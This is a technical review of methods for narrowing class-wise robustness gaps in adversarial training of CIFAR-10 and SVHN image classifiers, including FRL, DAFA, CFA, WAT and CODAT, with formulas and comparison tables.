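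A gap can always be removed by giving up enough robustness on the other classes. For example, a network that guessed at random would have a robust accuracy of about 10% on every class. A more useful measure is how much robustness the other classes lose for each point that the weak class gains. The data can limit training by making that loss large.

Some increase in average robust error is normal when a new objective narrows the gap between classes. If the original training already reached the lowest possible average, another classifier can only match or raise it. In the bell-curve example, making the two classes equally robust raised the average error by 2.3 points. If a new objective improves both the weakest class and the average, the original training had not minimized average robust error on new pictures.

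### Giving weak classes more weight

Benz and colleagues tried an early and very simple rule. They multiply the loss on each class c by a weight $\gamma_c$, which starts at 1. After each epoch they compare the class's accuracy $\tau_c$ with the overall accuracy $\zeta$ and update the weight:

$$\gamma_c \leftarrow \gamma_c + \begin{cases} +0.05 & \text{if } \tau_c \le \zeta\\ -0.05 & \text{if } \tau_c > \zeta\end{cases}$$

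The step is the same size whether a class is 1 point or 30 points below the average. The formula also has no lower limit on the weight, so a class that stayed above the average for 20 epochs in a row would reach zero.

With ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy on cat, the weakest class, was more than 30 points below the average. The rule reduced this gap to about 15 points. Cat gained about 7 points, but average robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so more than half of the narrowing came from the fall in the average. The other nine classes must have lost an average of about 10 points each.

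The rule also narrowed the gap without adversarial training. The weakest class's shortfall in clean accuracy dropped from about 9 points to less than 3, while average accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 91.1%. Minimising an unweighted average loss therefore contributes to the gap in standard training too.

Benz and colleagues also tried fixed weights, apparently with standard training. Giving cats 10 times the normal weight raised clean accuracy on cats from 83.7% to 84.1% and lowered the average by 2.1 points. A weight of 100 raised cats to 97.0%, but the average fell to 60.9% because the other classes lost an average of 37 points. With that weight, the network presumably predicts "cat" for any ambiguous image, so its high accuracy on cats doesn't mean that it recognises them better.

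### Taking robustness from a similar class

Many cat images are misclassified as dogs, so Tian and colleagues tried to improve results on cats by weakening the robustness training for dogs. They lowered β, the robustness weight in TRADES, from 6 to 0.5 for dogs and left it at 6 for every other class.

Under the Temperature-PGD attack, robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats and fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs. Dogs lost 1.2 points for each point cats gained, a far better rate than under the reweighting rule. The experiment is also good evidence about cause, because changing one number in the objective moved the boundary between two classes.

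But it does little for the gap between animals and vehicles. If the other classes stayed about the same, the four weakest would be within about 3 points of one another, and cat would still be about 46 points behind automobile.

Tian and colleagues then combined the lower β for dogs with the white backgrounds they had put behind the test cats. Robust accuracy for cats reached 43.5%. The lower β alone had added 7.4 points and the backgrounds alone 14.1, but together they added only 17.3, so the two changes seem to correct errors on some of the same pictures. One would expect this overlap if the backgrounds and the training objective both contribute to cats being mistaken for dogs.

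DAFA, the method from Lee and colleagues, applies the same idea to every pair of classes. After 70 epochs of ordinary TRADES, it calculates $p_i(j)$, the average probability that the network gives to class j on attacked pictures of class i. A high $p_i(i)$ means that class i is easy, and a high $p_i(j)$ means that i resembles j. Each class then gets the weight

$$W_i = 1+\lambda\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\mathbf 1\{p_i(i)<p_j(j)\}\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)-\mathbf 1\{p_i(i)>p_j(j)\}\,p_j(i)\,p_i(i)\Big)$$

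where $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the strength. Whatever a hard class gains, an easier class loses, so the average weight stays at 1. Suppose the network gives attacked cats a probability of 0.20 for "dog" and 0.02 for "automobile", and gives attacked dogs and automobiles 0.45 and 0.70 for their own classes. With λ = 1, cat takes 0.09 from dog but only 0.014 from automobile. The final weight multiplies both the class's ordinary loss and its perturbation radius.

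A variant of the three bell curves shows why reducing one class's error harms a close neighbour less than a distant one. The middle class is centred at 0, one neighbour at 2 and the other at −4, all with a standard deviation of 1 and with boundaries halfway between the centres. Moving the nearer boundary to cut the middle class's error by 2 percentage points raises the close neighbour's error by 2.2 points, whereas making the same cut by moving the farther boundary raises the distant neighbour's error by 8.8 points.

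On CIFAR-10, DAFA raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 21.3% to 30.5% under Adaptive Auto Attack and lowered the average only from 49.8% to 49.1%. Most of the gain came from the loss weights, which alone raised the weakest class to 28.1%, while the radii alone raised it to 23.6%. With a wide residual network, the weakest class gained 8.0 points and the average lost 1.0.

### Limits on each class's error

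Xu and colleagues took a more direct approach with Fair Robust Learning (FRL). It minimises the average robust error subject to limits on how far any class may exceed the average:

$$\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f,i)-\mathcal R_{\text{nat}}(f)\le\tau_1,\qquad \mathcal R_{\text{bndy}}(f,i)-\mathcal R_{\text{bndy}}(f)\le\tau_2\qquad\text{for every class } i$$

FRL limits each class's natural error and boundary error, which add up to its robust error. It starts from a network that is already robust and measures both errors for each class on 300 held-out pictures of that class. If a class exceeds a limit, FRL increases the weight on that kind of error in proportion to the excess, trains the network further and measures again.

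Weighting was a poor way to reduce boundary error. When Xu and colleagues gave boundary error on the deer class up to 4.5 times the normal weight, the boundary error fell, but the clean error on deer rose. Raising the training radius for deer reduced boundary error without raising clean error. Their full method therefore adjusts both weights and radii, with no radius above 16/255.

Compared with PGD training, FRL with limits of 5 points raised average robust accuracy from 43.6% to 47.3% and robust accuracy in the weakest class from 17.3% to 30.5%. Some of this improvement doesn't depend on treating classes differently, since FRL uses a TRADES-style loss and ordinary TRADES already reached 50.7% on average and 22.4% in the weakest class. Compared with TRADES, FRL gained 8.1 points in the weakest class and lost 3.4 on average.

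FRL also exceeded its own limits on the test set. The worst class's clean error was 9.8 points above the average and the worst boundary error was 8.8 points above, though the limit for each was 5. An objective that limits the gap therefore doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold on new images. On SVHN, FRL raised average robustness from the 53.6% of PGD training to 56.1%, and robustness in the weakest class from 26.3% to 36.0%, so narrowing the gap doesn't always reduce average robustness.

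### Smaller or larger radii for weak classes

CFA, from Wei and colleagues, changes the radii in the opposite direction. If a network has robust accuracy $t_k$ on the training pictures of class k, the radius for that class in the next epoch is

$$\varepsilon_k=(\lambda_1+t_k)\,\varepsilon$$

With $\lambda_1$ = 0.5 and the usual radius of 8/255, CFA uses a radius of 6.4/255 for a class at 30% and 10.4/255 for a class at 80%. When combined with TRADES, CFA scales β in a similar way, so the loss gives more weight to clean accuracy for the hard classes.

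Under AutoAttack, the class-specific radii raised the weakest class's robust accuracy from 20.1% to 22.8% with PGD training and from 21.7% to 22.5% with TRADES. Adding the class-specific β brought TRADES to 23.8%. The averages also rose slightly. The complete method, which also averages parameters selectively, reached 24.4% with PGD training and 26.5% with TRADES.

CFA improves the weak classes mainly by improving the network as a whole. With PGD training, the gap between the weakest class and the average shrank only from 26.6 to 25.7 points, and with TRADES it shrank from 26.6 to 23.6. These results show that ordinary training leaves the average lower than it could be, but they are weaker evidence that the training objective causes the gap.

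Both larger and smaller training radii help the weak classes. Lee and colleagues trained networks to tell birds from cats and found that the class with the larger radius did better on both clean and attacked pictures. The difference between the two radii moves the boundary. CFA reduces the radius for several similar animals at once, so it may hardly move the boundaries between them and instead help by preserving clean accuracy. But changing the radii alone had a small effect in either direction, between 0.8 and 2.7 points in these CIFAR-10 tests. Differences between training runs could account for part of that effect, and even a real improvement wouldn't necessarily confirm the explanation for it.

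### Training for the worst mix of classes

Another approach replaces the average loss with the loss on whichever class is currently worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_k\ R_k(\theta)$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss on attacked pictures of class k. This is the objective of WAT (worst-class adversarial training). WAT treats training as a game between the network, which lowers the losses, and a set of class weights, which move towards the classes with the highest losses. It updates the weights with Hedge, a standard algorithm for such games.

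Training on a single class at a time can be unstable, since another class may become the worst as soon as the first improves. Several methods therefore look for the worst mix of classes that isn't too far from an equal mix, an approach called distributionally robust optimisation. They differ mainly in how they measure "too far". FAAL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and finds the mix with a convex optimisation method. CODAT, from Zhi and colleagues, uses the χ² divergence, which gives a formula for the weights. With K classes, a mean class loss of $\bar R$ and a standard deviation of s across classes, the weight on class k is

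$$p_k=\frac1K\left(1+\sqrt{\eta}\;\frac{R_k-\bar R}{s}\right)$$

Substituting these weights into the objective turns it into

$$\min_\theta\ \bar R+\sqrt{\eta}\,s$$

CODAT therefore minimises the average loss plus a penalty, scaled by η, for differences between classes. Zhi and colleagues found that η = 0.3 worked best for an 18-layer network. With that setting, a class whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets 1.55 times the normal weight, and a class one standard deviation below gets 0.45 times.

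However, the formula can produce negative weights, so it isn't valid for every set of losses. With η = 0.8, the value chosen for a larger network, any class whose loss is more than 1.1 standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight. Minimising the objective would then increase that class's loss. This could happen to automobile, since its robust accuracy was about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean in Tian and colleagues' PGD-trained network. At η = 0.3 its weight would be low but positive. In the 18-layer comparison, CODAT beat the other fairness methods in almost every class, and automobile was the exception, which is consistent with a low weight.

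Training that penalizes differences in robustness between classes can reduce the penalty by making the best class less robust as well as by making the worst class more robust. Results for these methods therefore need to include the robustness of both classes.

### Sharper labels for hard classes

An objective can also treat classes differently by smoothing their labels by different amounts. A smoothing coefficient of 0.2 lowers the correct class's target probability to 80%. In its first experiment, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* compared a network trained with 0.2 for every class with one trained with 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones.

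Under a PGD attack, robust accuracy in the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%. Average accuracy rose from 52.1% to 52.4%, so the other eight classes lost about 1.5 points on average. ABSLD, the method built on this result, distills a larger robust network into a smaller one and sharpens the larger network's predicted probabilities for the classes where the smaller network has the highest error.

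The same paper argues that bias comes mainly from the samples' characteristics and not from the optimisation. Its argument starts with a network trained on equally smooth labels for both classes, where only the data can make one class harder. But in its own experiment, changing only the smoothness of the labels narrowed the gap. The samples may explain which class is harder, while the choice of labels affects how much harder it is.

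Another option is to penalise confusion between classes. Benz and colleagues tried this using the confusion matrix but gave up because the penalty either lowered overall accuracy a lot or barely changed the gap. Jin and colleagues later succeeded with a penalty on the spectral norm of the robust confusion matrix. If the search had stopped in 2020, the earlier failure could easily have looked like evidence that the data made the gap unavoidable.

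### Gains for weak classes and losses for strong ones

The table compares the robust accuracy of 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 before and after each change, at a radius of 8/255. The first six rows come from one comparison by Zhi and colleagues, in which every change starts from PGD training and is tested with AutoAttack. Their comparison includes TRADES, which treats all classes alike, and two further methods for uneven robustness, BAT and CFOL. CFA and DAFA each start from their own TRADES baseline. CFA was also tested with AutoAttack, and DAFA with Adaptive Auto Attack.

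| Method | Average (%) | Weakest class (%) | Shortfall (points) | Mean change in the other nine classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 47.0 → 49.5 | 18.8 → 24.5 | 28.2 → 25.0 | +2.2 |
| FRL | 47.0 → 46.1 | 18.8 → 26.4 | 28.2 → 19.7 | −1.9 |
| BAT | 47.0 → 44.9 | 18.8 → 21.9 | 28.2 → 23.0 | −2.7 |
| CFOL | 47.0 → 43.0 | 18.8 → 22.1 | 28.2 → 20.9 | −4.8 |
| WAT | 47.0 → 46.8 | 18.8 → 30.9 | 28.2 → 15.9 | −1.6 |
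| CODAT | 47.0 → 46.6 | 18.8 → 32.3 | 28.2 → 14.3 | −2.0 |
| CFA | 48.3 → 50.1 | 21.7 → 26.5 | 26.6 → 23.6 | +1.5 |
| DAFA | 49.8 → 49.1 | 21.3 → 30.5 | 28.5 → 18.5 | −1.9 |

The last column assumes that the same class was weakest before and after. If another class took its place, the other nine lost slightly more than the table shows.

WAT, CODAT and DAFA narrow the gap mostly by improving the weakest class. With CODAT, the weakest class gained 13.5 points and the other nine lost a combined 18, or 1.3 points for each point gained. That is about a tenth of the loss under Benz and colleagues' rule. CODAT and WAT differ by 1.4 points in the weakest class, which is no more than the standard error of a single class's accuracy, so their order is uncertain.

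The choice of baseline affects how much these methods appear to help the weakest class and how much they appear to lower the average. PGD training is a fairly weak baseline, and just switching to TRADES adds 5.7 points to the weakest class and 2.5 to the average. Compared with TRADES, CODAT is 7.8 points better in the weakest class and 3.0 worse on average, while FRL is only 1.9 better in the weakest class and 3.4 worse on average.

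A larger network can ease the trade-off between average and weakest-class robustness. With a wide residual network, CODAT raised average robustness from PGD training's 47.5% to 50.2%, and weakest-class robustness from 22.3% to 33.4%. TRADES had a higher average than CODAT, at 52.2%, but a lower weakest-class result, at 27.7%.

As with hypersphere embedding, a weaker attack can make the weakest class look more robust than it is. CFOL's gain over PGD training on that class was 10.3 points under a 100-step PGD attack but only 3.3 under AutoAttack.

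The gap can also shrink when robustness falls overall. On SVHN, BAT reduced the gap between average and weakest-class robust accuracy from 15.3 to 8.8 points, but the average fell from 47.3% to 24.6% and the weakest class fell from 31.9% to 15.8%. Any measure based only on differences between classes can improve in this way while accuracy gets worse.

Zhi and colleagues propose a measure that takes both into account, the fairness elasticity coefficient:

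$$\mathrm{FEC}=\exp\!\left(\frac{A_{\text{worst}}-A^{0}_{\text{worst}}}{A^{0}_{\text{worst}}}+\frac{\bar A-\bar A^{0}}{\bar A^{0}}\right)$$

where A is robust accuracy and the superscript 0 marks the baseline. It penalises a fall in the average, but relative changes are misleading when the weakest class starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, CODAT raised the weakest class from 1% to 2% under AutoAttack, which is one more picture out of 100, and scored 2.81. On CIFAR-10 it protected 135 more pictures out of 1,000 in the weakest class and scored only 2.03.

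### How small the gap has become

CODAT has the smallest shortfall under AutoAttack in these comparisons, at 14.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.7 on SVHN. The gap between the best and worst classes is larger, because the best class lies above the average. Zhi and colleagues plotted the distribution of class accuracies on CIFAR-10 and found two peaks for every method, one for strong classes and one for weak. CODAT brought the peaks closest together but didn't merge them.

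Making the intervention stronger doesn't close the rest of the gap. Lee and colleagues varied DAFA's λ, which sets how much weight moves from easy classes to hard ones. The first row is ordinary TRADES.

| λ | Average robust accuracy (%) | Weakest class (%) | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.8 | 21.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.5 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 23.5 |
| 1.0 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 18.5 |
| 1.5 | 48.4 | 32.0 | 16.4 |
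| 2.0 | 47.4 | 29.3 | 18.1 |

The first increase in λ lowers average robustness by about 0.06 points for each point the weakest class gains. Between 1.0 and 1.5, the loss is about 0.5 points per point gained, and beyond that both average robustness and the weakest class's accuracy fall. The weakest class's accuracy varies by about a point between runs, so these ratios are rough, but average robustness clearly drops much less per point gained at first than it does later. Similarly, as CODAT's η rises from 0.1 to 2, average robust accuracy keeps falling, while the weakest class first improves and then gets worse.

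This pattern fits the idea that the data make it hard to equalize robustness across classes. Once the boundary between cats and dogs has moved far enough in favor of cats, dogs or another similar animal becomes the weakest class. Helping all the animals at once would require giving up robustness on vehicles, but few attacked cats are misclassified as vehicles, so moving the boundaries between cats and vehicles helps few cats.

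Part of the limit may come from generalisation instead. A network that correctly classifies every training picture under attack has almost no loss on any class, so changing the class weights has little effect. A method that generalised better from the same pictures might therefore narrow the gap further, even if no choice of class weights can.
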